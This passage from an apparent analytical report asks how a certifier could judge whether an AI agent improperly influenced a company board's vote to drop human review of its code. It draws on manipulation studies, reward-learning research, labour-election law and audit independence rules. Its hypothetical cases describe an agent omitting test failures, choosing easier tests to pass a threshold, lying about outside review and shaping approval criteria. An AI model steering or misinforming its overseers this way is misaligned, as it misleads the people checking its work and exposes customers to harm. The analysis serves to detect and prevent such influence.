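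Intent is harder, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model. Carroll and colleagues count behaviour as intended if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They also discuss a definition adapted from criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Checking foresight requires access to the system's model of the world, which is not explicit in a language model. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intent so that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its objective. An agent could not have intended an approval in this sense if nothing in its objective depended on approvals.

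A certifier could get better evidence by giving many copies of the agent identical test results that include failures, and telling half that their summary will go to an approving board and half that it will go to an archive. If only the summaries for the board omit the failures, planning is a likely explanation. This experiment would miss an agent that recognised that it was being tested, or one that omitted failures in every summary.

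A certifier can partly assess covertness by checking what the company disclosed to the board. It is harder to establish whether members understood the agent's influence. Their denials are weak evidence, as the trial with the analysts showed, and Carroll and colleagues warn that asking may prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

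Using harm as the test requires a judgement about which changes in a person are bad. Definitions of manipulation also usually concern harm to the person manipulated, but if the board wrongly drops the human check, the damage falls mainly on the company's customers, and the board members may suffer very little.

As Sabour's experiment suggested, the agent's language is easy to observe but an unreliable guide to its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, reports experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants talked to a model that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a model that had a covert goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read information cards.

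In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the first model's responses contained such cues, compared with 8.8% of the second's. Both models had more effect than the cards on three of the four measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In other experiments, however, the instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's existing beliefs about investments and reversed more people's preferences between health supplements.

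### Influence compared with what?

The outcome standard avoids questions about the agent's aims by asking only what difference its account made. For a group of comparable boards,

influence = P(approve | AI's account) − P(approve | comparison material).

When the comparison material is a neutral file, the term after the minus sign is the counterfactual approval rate: how often comparable overseers would approve if they had seen that file instead. The formula is simple, but the answer depends heavily on the comparison. Here are some invented figures:

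| What comparable boards see | Share that approve |
|---|---|
| The proposal and no other information | 30% |
| A neutral file | 60% |
| The agent's account | 85% |

The agent's influence is 55 points compared with no information and 25 points compared with the neutral file. Both figures are correct, but the first includes the 30 points that a neutral file would also have added, so it mostly shows that boards are more willing to approve things they know about. The second is closer to what a certifier wants, because it isolates what the agent's account added to a fair presentation of the evidence.

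A neutral file does not fully remove the problem, because if the agent chose the tests, a neutral author who summarises them is still working from the agent's choices. If an outside engineer had run the tests, boards might approve only 50% of the time, which would raise the measured influence to 35 points. Without the agent at all, there would have been no proposal to vote on. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty for recommendation software, whose absence could mean random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all.

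Even in a careful experiment, researchers have to choose which influence to measure. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with cards that favoured one side, so their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with balanced cards would have measured a different influence and might have shown larger effects.

The 25 points are also an average, but the certifier has to judge a particular approval. Out of 100 boards, 85 approve when given the agent's account. At least 25 of those 85 would have refused if given the neutral file, and at most 40, because only 40 of the 100 boards refuse on that file. So if nothing else is known about a board that approved, the chance that the agent changed its decision is between 29% and 47%. The rates alone cannot narrow this range, because the agent's account may have led some boards to refuse when they would otherwise have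 approved.

### Informing the board without steering it

Research on how AI systems learn their goals gives a more precise idea of what good influence looks like. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that acts on what people want while still learning what that is. Such an agent might influence the learning process so that it ends up with a goal that is easier to achieve. The paper defines two safeguards against this.

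A learning process is unriggable if nothing the agent does can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. If h is everything that happens, π is the agent's way of behaving and e(h) is the average goal learned from h, then

Σₕ P(h | π) · e(h) is the same for every π.

A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the goal, and the agent's experience matters only as evidence about those facts. With R for a goal and μ for a possible state of the world,

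P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

Their running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer. If the parents always agree, the child only learns their view, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother would always say banker and the father would always say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. An agent that can decide which board member to brief, or when to call the vote, is in much the same position.

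An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another example, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will aim for its opponent's victory. The chance that it will aim for a white win is still one half, as is the chance for black, but it can now achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier. Approval rates can hide similar influence. If boards approve 60 of 100 proposals on the neutral file and 60 on the agent's account, the average influence is zero, even though the agent's account could have changed which 60 they approve. A certifier should therefore compare approval rates for each proposal, or at least separately for safe and unsafe ones.

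The stricter definition, uninfluenceability, is attractive because the agent may tell the board about the world but may not change how the board would judge a given set of facts. It also explains when selected evidence does damage. Forty favourable results will mislead members who mistake them for a fair sample, but members who know how the agent picks its results can allow for the selection.

But an agent can steer even a perfectly rational board by choosing the tests. Suppose the board starts out 80% confident that a proposal is safe and approves only if its confidence reaches 90%. With tests that revealed the truth, it would approve exactly the safe proposals, 80% of the total. Now suppose the agent picks easier tests, which every safe proposal passes and 44% of unsafe ones pass too. The board knows these rates and accounts for them, so its confidence after a pass is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 ×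 0.44) ≈ 90.1%, and it approves. It now approves 89% of proposals, including 44% of the unsafe ones. The board's average confidence is still 80%, so the agent has not rigged its beliefs, but it has changed the votes because they depend on a threshold.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Human oversight is useful largely because people can change their minds partway through, so uninfluenceability works better as an ideal than as a property to certify.

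### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a formal counterpart to the third standard, which forbids certain routes. It divides the world into ordinary parts, which an agent may use to reach its goal, and "delicate" parts, which it may not. Delicate parts, such as a person's political beliefs, are those where what we want is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. The paper's training method scores each action as if the delicate parts had developed the way they would have under some default action, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

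A certifier could use the same idea to split up the agent's influence. Let S be what the members learn about the test results, and let Z be their liking for the agent, their tiredness and their reluctance to seem obstructive. Then

influence by forbidden routes = P(approve | S from the agent, Z from the agent) − P(approve | S from the agent, Z from neutral treatment).

In the invented example, suppose 80% of boards approve when they read the agent's account without the flattery and pressure. Those forbidden influences then account for five of the 25 points. The other 20 are acceptable if the list allows the agent to select results, but some of them may not be if it forbids misleading selection.

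The routes become much harder to separate over time. Members learn something about the agent's work from a good test result in March, which is allowed, but the result also makes them less inclined to check the next one, which may not be allowed. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments cannot identify effects along particular routes over more than one step unless researchers add further assumptions.

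Training an agent this way would not settle the matter either. In a toy example, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the shortest path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The specially trained agent takes the long way round, but if the person falls in by accident, it uses the short path. Similarly, an agent trained not to cultivate the board's trust could still benefit from trust the board already had. It could also build trust as a side effect. In the paper's simulation of a recommendation system, users' tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random.

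### The standards applied to five cases

The differences between the standards are easiest to see when all four face the same cases. Suppose that:

1. The agent wins the deciding vote by pointing out a genuine result that everyone had missed.
2. The agent reports forty results accurately and leaves out less favourable ones.
3. The agent praises the members' judgement, and nobody's vote changes.
4. The agent falsely says that an outside engineer has checked its payment code. The members rely on this, but they would have approved on a neutral file for other reasons.
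5. A year ago, the agent helped write the approval criteria and suggested counting only failures that customers notice. Today's vote applies those criteria without any further help from it.

| Case | No manipulation | No changed outcome | No forbidden route | Sound conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True correction | Stands | Spoiled, unless a neutral file would have had the same effect | Stands | Stands if the rules let the agent argue |
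| 2. Selected facts | Spoiled if the selection was deliberate and hidden | Spoiled if a neutral file would have led to refusal | Spoiled if the list bans such selection and it moved the vote | Spoiled if the rules required fuller evidence |
| 3. Idle flattery | Depends on whether an attempt is enough | Stands | Stands | Spoiled if the rules treat flattery as serious |
| 4. Needless lie | Spoiled | Stands | Unclear | Spoiled |
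| 5. Old criteria | Probably stands | Depends on how far back the comparison starts | Depends on the list | Depends on how far back the rules reach |

The outcome standard does badly on its own because it can spoil an approval when the agent corrected a mistake and let one stand when the agent lied. Including the overlooked result in the neutral file helps with the correction, but only if readers notice it. The lie is also a problem for the forbidden-routes standard. The members' reason for approving came from a forbidden source, but they would have voted the same way without it, so a certifier has to decide whether the standard protects members' reasons or only their votes.

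Influence through the selection of facts is the most common case, because every short summary leaves things out. A certifier will usually be unable to prove that an omission was deliberate, but can much more easily check whether the members also had a neutral file and time to read it.

The main argument for judging conditions is that the certifier can work from records of the decision, without having to establish the agent's intentions or estimate how a different vote would have gone. One drawback is that a harmless compliment could spoil a good approval, so the rules need to separate trivial breaches from serious ones. The certificate also proves less, since improper influence could get through even when everyone follows the rules. The certifier can still use the other standards, drawing on a list of forbidden routes to write the rules and a comparison with the neutral file to help judge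 whether a breach was likely to matter.

The old criteria remain difficult under any standard. If the comparison begins today, both groups of boards apply the same criteria, so it misses any influence from the agent's earlier help. If it begins a year ago, nobody knows what the board would have written instead. The agent's suggestion may also have been good. A certifier can at least recalculate the failure rate under other reasonable definitions of failure. If the rate stays below the board's 0.5% limit under all of them, the agent's old suggestion did not decide this vote. If counting every failure pushes the rate over the limit, the approval depends on that suggestion, and the board should decide again which failures to count.

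## How labour law judges whether a vote was free

US labour officials have judged votes by the conditions surrounding them since the 1940s, so a certifier who chose that standard could draw on their precedents. Employees of private American companies can vote on whether a union should bargain for them. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency, runs these elections and certifies the results. When the loser complains that the winner campaigned unfairly, the NLRB must decide whether the vote still shows what the employees wanted.

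### A speech in the president's office

In *General Shoe* (1948), the decision that set the standard, employees of a shoe plant in Pulaski, Tennessee, voted against a union. The day before the vote, the company's president called them to his office in groups of 20 to 25 and read each group the same harsh anti-union speech. Supervisors had also visited employees at home to argue the company's case.

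The NLRB found nothing illegal in this. Congress had decided in 1947 that an employer's opinions cannot count as an unfair labour practice, the statute's term for a violation, unless they contain a threat or a promise. The president's speech contained neither. The NLRB nevertheless ordered a new election on 16 April 1948, the date given in its *Board Decisions*. According to a commentary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, the NLRB read the protection for speech as covering only accusations of unfair labour practices, and treated the validity of an election as a separate question.

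The NLRB compared its job to running a laboratory experiment. Teeter (2003), in *Dueling Democracies*, quotes the passage in which it undertook to find out employees' "uninhibited desires" under conditions "as nearly ideal as possible". If conditions fell too far below that standard, the NLRB would run the vote again. Lawful conduct can therefore void a vote, just as dust in a sample can ruin a chemist's measurement even if nobody broke a rule by letting it in. The new vote is a repeat measurement, not a punishment. The president's choice of room mattered because employees would have seen his office as the place where the company decided their future.

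The comparison is weaker in one respect, because the NLRB cannot run a control, as a chemist usually can. It has a single vote and no matching group of employees who never heard the speech, so it can inspect the conditions but cannot measure their effect. A certifier looking at the software company's vote has the same limitation.

### From objection to certificate

Amazon's challenge to a 2022 vote at its warehouse on Staten Island, New York, went through most stages of the procedure. According to the NLRB's *Hearing Officer's Report on Objections*, 8,325 employees could vote, and the count was 2,654 for the Amazon Labor Union and 2,131 against. Amazon filed 25 objections and later withdrew one. Of the rest, twelve accused the NLRB's own regional office of misconduct and twelve accused the union. The NLRB moved the case to a different region, where a hearing officer took evidence by video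 over 24 working days.

Amazon had a heavy burden of proof. The NLRB presumes that ballots cast under its safeguards reflect what employees want, so the objecting side must produce facts that raise a reasonable doubt about the election's fairness. Those facts must normally come from the "critical period" between the request for an election and the vote, which here ran from 22 December 2021 to 30 March 2022. Earlier conduct counts mainly when it helps explain later events.

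Amazon did not have to prove that anyone changed their vote. The NLRB applies an objective test, under which it considers whether a party's conduct reasonably tended to interfere with employees' free choice. It weighs nine factors:

- how many incidents there were;
- how severe they were, and whether they were likely to frighten voters;
- how many voters experienced them;
- how close they came to the election;
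- how far they stayed in voters' minds;
- how widely other voters heard about them;
- whether misconduct by the other side cancelled them out;
- how close the vote was;
- how far the accused party was responsible.

An objective test has a practical advantage when ballots are secret. To establish the actual effect of a threat, officials would have to ask people how they voted and why, and the answers might be unreliable. The objecting side still has to show that the conduct reached employees who could vote.

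The NLRB is more tolerant of misconduct by outsiders, such as employees who campaign on their own. It voids an election over their behaviour only if they created a general atmosphere of fear that made a free vote impossible. It reasons that outsiders have less influence over voters than the people who control, or seek to control, working conditions, and that neither the employer nor the union can stop the misconduct.

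The hearing officer recommended rejecting all of Amazon's remaining objections. Amazon had alleged, for example, that officials turned voters away, but the only such voter it could name acknowledged she had chosen to leave the voting tent.

The NLRB certifies the result if objections fail and orders a rerun if they succeed. *Keeping the Faith* (Teeter, 1990) explains that an employer generally cannot appeal a certification directly. It has to refuse to bargain and then contest the NLRB's order in court. Amazon's case had reached the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court by October 2026, according to Law360's *NLRB Says Amazon's Union Vote Challenges Fall Short*. That was four and a half years after the vote, and few AI models stay in use that long.

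### Rules that avoid arguing about effects

Weighing nine factors takes time and invites dispute, so the NLRB has also adopted some fixed rules. *Peerless Plywood* (1953) forbids employers and unions from giving speeches to assembled employees on working time in the 24 hours before a vote. The NLRB thought such speeches played on the mood of a crowd and gave the speaker an unfair advantage, since the other side had no time to reply. Leaflets are still allowed during those hours, as are voluntary meetings on employees' own time.

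*Milchem* (1968) bars representatives of either side from holding prolonged conversations, on any subject, with employees waiting in line to vote. A passing greeting does not void an election. The NLRB wanted voters to have the last few minutes before voting to themselves. Banning all extended talk also means officials don't have to reconstruct what people said.

The NLRB's *Election-related content* includes both rules in its list of forbidden conduct, and they appear to be in force in December 2026. How strictly the NLRB applies them is disputed. In October, Law360's *Hospital Tells DC Circ. Talks Tainted Nurses Union Election* reported that a hospital had accused the NLRB of misapplying precedent by excusing union campaigning just before a vote.

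A separate, broader rule is less secure. In 2024 the NLRB prohibited employers from making employees attend meetings about unionisation at any time, not only on the last day before a vote. Its new Republican members declined to overturn that ruling in a certification dispute in February 2026 (Brill, 2026, *NLRB Won't Ax Captive Audience Ruling In Certification Row*). The agency's top lawyer listed it among precedents to revisit in a memo of 26 August, the law firm Benesch reports. Overturning the 2024 ruling would leave the 24-hour rule in place.

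The NLRB has had much more trouble settling on a rule about lies. In *Hollywood Ceramics* (1962), it said it would void an election if one side had substantially misrepresented something important too late for the other side to answer. It abandoned this rule in *Shopping Kart* (1977), restored it in *General Knit* (1978) and abandoned it again in *Midland National* (1982). Judging the truth of campaign claims had caused delay and inconsistent rulings, and the NLRB concluded that employees could recognise propaganda and discount it.

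*Midland National* is still the law, with an exception for forged documents that leave voters unable to recognise propaganda. A union can print a false wage figure on its own leaflet but not on forged company letterhead, because voters can discount a claim only if they know who is making it. The NLRB also voids elections when someone alters an NLRB document so that the agency appears to favour a side.

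### When the officials are at fault

The NLRB's own officials can also disturb the "laboratory conditions" it seeks for elections. For decades the Board tended to ignore apparent bias among its officials unless the bias could have changed votes. In 1938 it upheld an election although two of its representatives had allegedly bet on the result, because a bet could not have affected the count.

The NLRB took a stricter view in *Athbro Precision Engineering* (1967). It unanimously voided a union's election victory because an official supervising the election had drunk beer with a union representative during a break in the voting, although there was no evidence that this influenced anyone. Under the new test, officials' conduct could void an election if it tended to destroy confidence in the process or could reasonably be read as undermining the NLRB's standards. A federal court later overturned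 the ruling, but the NLRB accepted the court's order for that case only and has continued to use the test. It has voided elections in which, for instance, an official improperly removed a ballot from the ballot bag or asked a union observer to translate the voting instructions.

Courts do not always go this far. In the Seventh Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. City Wide Insulation of Madison, Inc* (2004), an election took place six days late because the official who was supposed to run it had failed to turn up. The union won 15 to 5. The employer argued that its employees blamed the company for the delay. The court asked whether the irregularity had "materially affected" the result, called the case close and let the election stand. It distinguished earlier cases in which officials had seemed to take sides, because this official had only been absent. The chief judge dissented, arguing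 that the employer's evidence at least deserved a hearing.

The distinction makes some sense, because an absent official gives voters little reason to suspect bias. But the NLRB still has two tests, one about confidence in the process and one about the outcome, and a certifier would have to decide which to borrow.

### When a new vote may not help

Rerunning a vote does not necessarily restore fair conditions. Teeter's *Keeping the Faith* describes a 1950s case, *Fresh'nd-Aire*, in which an NLRB official attended two union organising meetings and played the piano at the union's party for workers. The NLRB voided the union's victory but ordered a new election within thirty days and refused to tell employees why it was needed. Employees apparently thought their employer had done something wrong. The union won again, but the appeals court refused to enforce the result because the NLRB had not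 cleared up the misunderstanding.

An employer's violations can make a fair rerun of the vote unlikely. In such cases, the Supreme Court held in *Gissel* (1969), the NLRB may order the employer to bargain with the union without another vote, provided the union had already shown majority support, usually through signed cards. The NLRB made these orders easier to obtain in *Cemex* (2023). According to Bloomberg Government's *Sixth Circuit Dumps NLRB's Cemex Ruling to Police Elections*, the *Cemex* rule allows them when an employer receives a valid demand for recognition and then commits unfair labour practices before the vote.

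The Sixth Circuit rejected *Cemex* in March 2026 because it thought the NLRB had already resolved the original dispute under *Gissel* and had no need to create a new standard, according to OnLabor's *March 9, 2026*. Proskauer's *Cemex Status Quo* reports that in April the Ninth Circuit upheld the order against the Cemex company, but relied on *Gissel* and did not rule on the new standard. On 19 October the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review Bargaining Order In Cemex Case*.

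*Cemex* may not last much longer. Bloomberg Government reported in March 2026 that observers expected the NLRB to overturn it once it had the votes. By tradition, overruling a precedent takes three votes, and Taft's *A New NLRB Majority* notes that Republicans gained a third in August. The new majority's first reversal, in September, concerned workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*, so *Cemex* appears to remain the NLRB's rule outside the Sixth Circuit as of early December.

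### Weak foundations and a doubtful premise

The Federalist Society commentary argues that laboratory conditions have no clear basis in the statute. The statute requires a secret ballot but does not mention objections or explain what should happen after an unfair campaign. The NLRB made the rules itself, and the Supreme Court has referred to them without ruling on whether the NLRB had the power to make them. This criticism would matter little to a private certifier, who could get the company to agree to the rules in advance.

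The commentary's complaint about uneven treatment is more relevant. An employer that breaks the rules risks an order to bargain, while a union that threatens violence risks only a rerun. In the Amazon case, the NLRB ruled that the alleged misconduct, which included threats to beat up an employee who opposed the union, would not have justified a new election even if Amazon had proved it. The commentary is openly partisan, and one threat is less likely to decide an election with a 523-vote margin than a close one. But under *General Shoe*, elections were to be voided only in rare and extreme cases, and that standard is hard to interpret if a beer meets it and a threat of violence does not.

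In *Dueling Democracies*, Teeter argues that the NLRB is inconsistent because it guards voters against its own officials but does little about other public officials who campaign. When a union alleged in the 1950s that a Louisiana sheriff had threatened Black employees, the NLRB dismissed the claim for lack of evidence, with almost no discussion.

The most serious challenge came from *Union Representation Elections: Law and Reality* (1976), a field study in which Getman, Goldberg and Herman tested the assumption that campaigns change votes. They interviewed 1,239 employees in 31 elections, near the start of the formal campaign and again after the vote. Employees' early attitudes and intentions correctly predicted 81% of their votes. Unlawful campaigning by employers had no reliable effect on how much support unions lost. Getman and colleagues concluded that the NLRB should stop policing most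 campaign speech, and its members cited the study when they abandoned the rule on false claims in 1977.

One reply is that the 19% of votes left unpredicted could be enough to decide an election. Amazon would have won on Staten Island if 262 people, 5.5% of those who cast valid votes, had voted no instead of yes. The 19% does not prove that campaigns decide elections, because some of those votes would have cancelled each other out. The first interviews also took place after the union had gathered enough support to request an election, and the employer may already have influenced some people by then. Nobody assigned the campaigns at random, so a simple comparison could hide their effect if employers campaigned hardest where they expected to lose.

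Dickens (1983) reanalysed the same data in *The Effect of Company Campaigns on Certification Elections* and found instead that threats and some lawful company tactics reduced votes for unions. Each tactic had a fairly small effect, but simulations suggested that whole campaigns could change the winner in many elections.

Even the original finding would offer little reassurance about AI, because employees have usually known their employer for years before a union election, and many have firm opinions about it. The analysts in Anthropic's trial had no such history with the four technical choices they had to make, and they mostly followed the agent. A board member deciding whether to trust unfamiliar test results may be more like those analysts than like a warehouse worker voting on a union.

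### The rules applied to the company board

The objective test would also work well for the software company. A certifier would ask whether the agent's conduct reasonably tended to interfere with the board members' own judgement. The case for such a test is stronger here than in a union election, because employees know if they felt threatened, while board members may be unable to say how the agent's summary affected them.

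However, some of the nine factors serve to separate an incident that reached six voters from one that reached six hundred, and they are not useful when all five members read the same summary. The closeness of the vote can also mislead, because a five-to-nothing result looks safe even though one misleading page could have swayed all five members.

A critical period would run from the day someone proposed dropping the human check until the vote. This would give the certifier a manageable set of records to examine, but it would leave out the trust that members built up from spring onwards and any approval criteria that the agent helped to write a year earlier. The NLRB allows earlier conduct to be considered when it explains later conduct, so the certifier could consider some of this earlier material, but only if they could connect it to something the agent did during the period.

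The 24-hour rule would stop the agent from presenting its case to the assembled board on the last day, like a small quiet period. Unlike in union elections, the rule would need an exception for new information, because the members should hear about a test that fails an hour before the vote. The rule also depends on an opponent having argued the other side all along, so that voters have two cases to compare on the last day, whereas the company's board would have only the agent's.

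The *Milchem* rule is easier to copy. Under a similar rule, members could not consult the agent about anything once they sat down to vote. The certifier could check this from a log without deciding whether any answer was slanted. But the gain is probably small, since most of the agent's influence is likely to come earlier.

The certifier should judge false claims by *Hollywood Ceramics* rather than by the rule the NLRB follows today. Employees can discount a union leaflet because they know the union wants their vote, and the employer will point out its errors. Board members, however, may read the agent's summary as a technical report, and nobody else is paid to find its errors. The forgery exception is still useful as a minimum. If the agent's own assessment were formatted like an outside engineer's review, members would not know whose claims they were reading.

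*Athbro* applies to whoever runs the decision. If the company let the agent schedule the meeting, take the minutes or count the votes, the agent would be both a campaigner and an election official, and an outsider could reasonably lose confidence in the result even if the count was right. The certifier would have a similar problem if it used the same model to review the records.

Labour law's lenient rule for outsiders does not work for certifying oversight decisions. Suppose the agent persuades an engineer, who then persuades two board members. In a union election, the NLRB would probably treat the engineer as independent and give the conversation little weight. A certifier who did the same would miss the agent's indirect influence on the board.

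### Where the comparison breaks down

A union election is meant to discover what employees want. If they voted freely, the result is right by definition, even if the union later disappoints them. The software company's board is trying to determine whether the agent's changes are safe without human review. That is a factual question, so members can get it wrong even when they vote freely.

This changes the harm done by restricting what people hear. Voters who are kept from hearing a campaign speech may be less informed, but their preferences are no less genuine, whereas a board that isn't shown a relevant test result can make a worse decision as a result.

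Labour law is also strictest about coercion, because an employer can dismiss people. The agent cannot dismiss a board member, and its influence comes mostly from choosing and presenting evidence. The NLRB has largely given up policing that kind of influence, having changed its mind three times about whether to police even plain falsehoods.

A large electorate is better protected than a small board against misconduct that sways a small share of voters. Suppose each yes voter had an independent 5% chance of being someone who would have voted no without the misconduct. On Staten Island that would be about 133 votes, far short of the 262 needed to change the result. On a board that approved by three to two, a single vote is enough, and the chance that at least one of the three depended on the misconduct is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%. The protection disappears at 10%, where the Staten Island result would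 be slightly more likely than not to depend on the misconduct, compared with a 27% chance for the board.

Secret ballots are also hard to apply to AI oversight. They protect employees from retaliation, but the company needs to know who approved the change and why, so the voting members sign a form. Signing makes them accountable and lets the certifier interview them. It may also discourage a member with doubts from casting the only no vote.

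The NLRB also relies on the losing side having a motive to challenge the result. Amazon had good reason to look for irregularities and could pay lawyers to argue about them for years. After a unanimous vote to drop the human check, nobody on the board has a similar motive. Customers and others who might object probably do not know the vote took place.

A rerun is also less likely to work for the board than for a union electorate. Union voters hear a new campaign from both sides, and the electorate changes a little as people leave and join, but the same five board members would return with the agent's summary still in mind. Telling them which parts were misleading, as the court in *Fresh'nd-Aire* would presumably have wanted, might correct particular facts, but it cannot restore the opinion they would have formed without the summary. When misconduct has spoiled the electorate, *Gissel* relies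 on evidence of what employees wanted beforehand, usually their signed cards. The company has no comparable evidence unless someone recorded each member's opinion before the summary arrived.

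## How audit rules judge independence, and how they extend to AI tools and records

Audit rules try to prevent influence by disqualifying reviewers whose ties to a company could bias them, even if they have done nothing wrong, whereas labour boards mostly deal with influence after a vote. The audit rules apply almost directly to the certifier, who is a paid outsider like an auditor. With some adjustment, they also apply to the board members, who review the agent's work.

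### Independence in fact and in appearance

Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on an auditor who can. An auditor is independent in fact if nothing biases their judgement, and independent in appearance if a well-informed outsider would believe that nothing does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires both. Under Rule 2-01 of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an accountant is not independent if they cannot exercise "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue the audit covers, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that they cannot.

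Appearance matters because investors who doubt an auditor's independence will take little confidence from the auditor's opinion, as the SEC has explained. Independence in fact needs rules too, because biased people often do not know that they are biased. A speaker from the SEC warned in 1950 that accountants may not recognise the influences on their own judgement, and may lack independence despite "the most complete integrity". The speaker thought that protecting against unconscious bias was by far the most important purpose of the rules. The analysts in Anthropic's trial, who repeated the agent's arguments as their own reasons, illustrate this warning well.

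The investor in Rule 2-01 is hypothetical and knows all the relevant facts. A secret payment therefore disqualifies an auditor even if no real investor learns of it, while a false rumour does not. For the software company, the equivalent might be a customer who knows who chose the tests, who wrote the summary and what each board member stood to gain. That customer might find nothing wrong with the members' finances and still doubt that the vote was independent, because the only document the members read came from the agent.

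When the SEC applies this standard, it first considers whether a relationship or service

- gives the auditor and the client a shared or conflicting interest;
- puts the auditor in the position of auditing their own work;
- has the auditor acting as the client's manager or employee;
- makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

The Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry body, pointed out that the SEC has since narrowed some of its detailed rules without changing the general standard. A general standard is useful because it covers arrangements that nobody foresaw. For example, no list of forbidden services for accountants mentions a certifier who checks an agent's records with the same model that wrote them, but a well-informed customer could reasonably object to this arrangement.

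### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under the Act, the auditor of a listed company cannot also keep its books, design its financial software, value its assets or run its internal audits, among other services. The lead partner on the audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand the job to someone else after five consecutive years. A firm also cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. The auditor is chosen by a committee of directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, not by management.

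Some evidence supports limiting the other services that auditors sell to their clients. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI audits from other industries, cites a finding that auditors tended to do lower-quality work when clients had shown interest in buying other services from them later. The case for rotating audit partners is more mixed. One study found few benefits, although companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new partner took over, which suggests that new partners find errors their predecessors missed. But a new partner also knows less about the company.

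The software company would face the same trade-off. Members who have never worked with the agent would not have the trust in it that others have built up since spring, but they also would not know which of its habits to watch for. Replacing one or two of the five members seems more sensible than replacing them all. A cooling-off rule would also keep the engineer who set up the agent off the board for a while. If nobody else understands the system, that engineer could answer the members' questions without voting.

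### Five threats on the company board

The main international ethics code for accountants, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, sorts the dangers to independence into five threats. All five could arise on the board:

- Self-interest is a stake in the answer. A member whose bonus depends on how quickly the team releases code gains from dropping the human check.
- Self-review means judging work that one did or helped with. A member who configured the agent would be assessing their own choices. The agent's summary is an even plainer case, because the agent is reporting on its own changes.
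- Advocacy means promoting a position so strongly that one can no longer judge it objectively. A member who persuaded management to buy the agent, or assured customers that it was reliable, would have to contradict themselves to vote no.
- Familiarity is sympathy or trust that comes from long contact. It affects every member who has used the agent for months.
- Intimidation is pressure, whether real or perceived. A manager who has already promised investors the savings can make a no vote feel risky.

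An accountant who finds such a threat has to judge how serious it is, again as a reasonable and informed outsider would. The accountant then removes the cause, adds a safeguard or turns down the work. In the board's case, the company could change the bonus and ask the advocate to abstain. Familiarity is harder to address because some of the members' trust is deserved.

Most of these threats come from people rather than the agent, so the company could remove nearly all of them and still get an influenced vote. Five members with no stake, no history with the agent and no impatient manager could still be swayed by forty selectively chosen results. Accountants address this problem with separate standards on evidence, which generally give more weight to records from an independent outside source than to the client's own, and a certifier needs similar standards.

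### Who picks and pays the auditor

A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how well rules about money can work. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to study all 473 eligible plants in two heavily polluted regions. These plants normally hired and paid private auditors, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator.

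The existing system was strict on paper. Auditing teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than proper measurements usually cost, so some auditors had presumably not taken all the readings they reported.

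Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new audit arrangement. Each plant had to accept an auditor chosen at random. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. A separate technical agency repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

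Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures were just below it. False passes were 23 percentage points, or about 80%, less common under the new arrangement. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more truthfully when a plant was not choosing and paying them. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

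The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new arrangement got all of them. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. A three-year limit on tenure had not been enough to keep the old system honest. Sarbanes-Oxley went less far than the experiment. It requires partners to rotate but lets the same firm stay for decades, and companies still pay their own auditors.

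A similar scheme for certifiers could have companies pay into a fund run by an insurer or trade body, which would assign certifiers at random and have a second certifier redo one case in five. But back-checks worked in Gujarat because pollution can be measured twice. A second certifier could recount the agent's failed tests or compare the summary with the logs again, but could not measure two weeks later how freely the members had voted. The Gujarat auditors also presumably knew when they were reporting false readings, whereas better incentives may do less for reviewers who sincerely believe what an agent has told them.

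### Independent people with dependent tools

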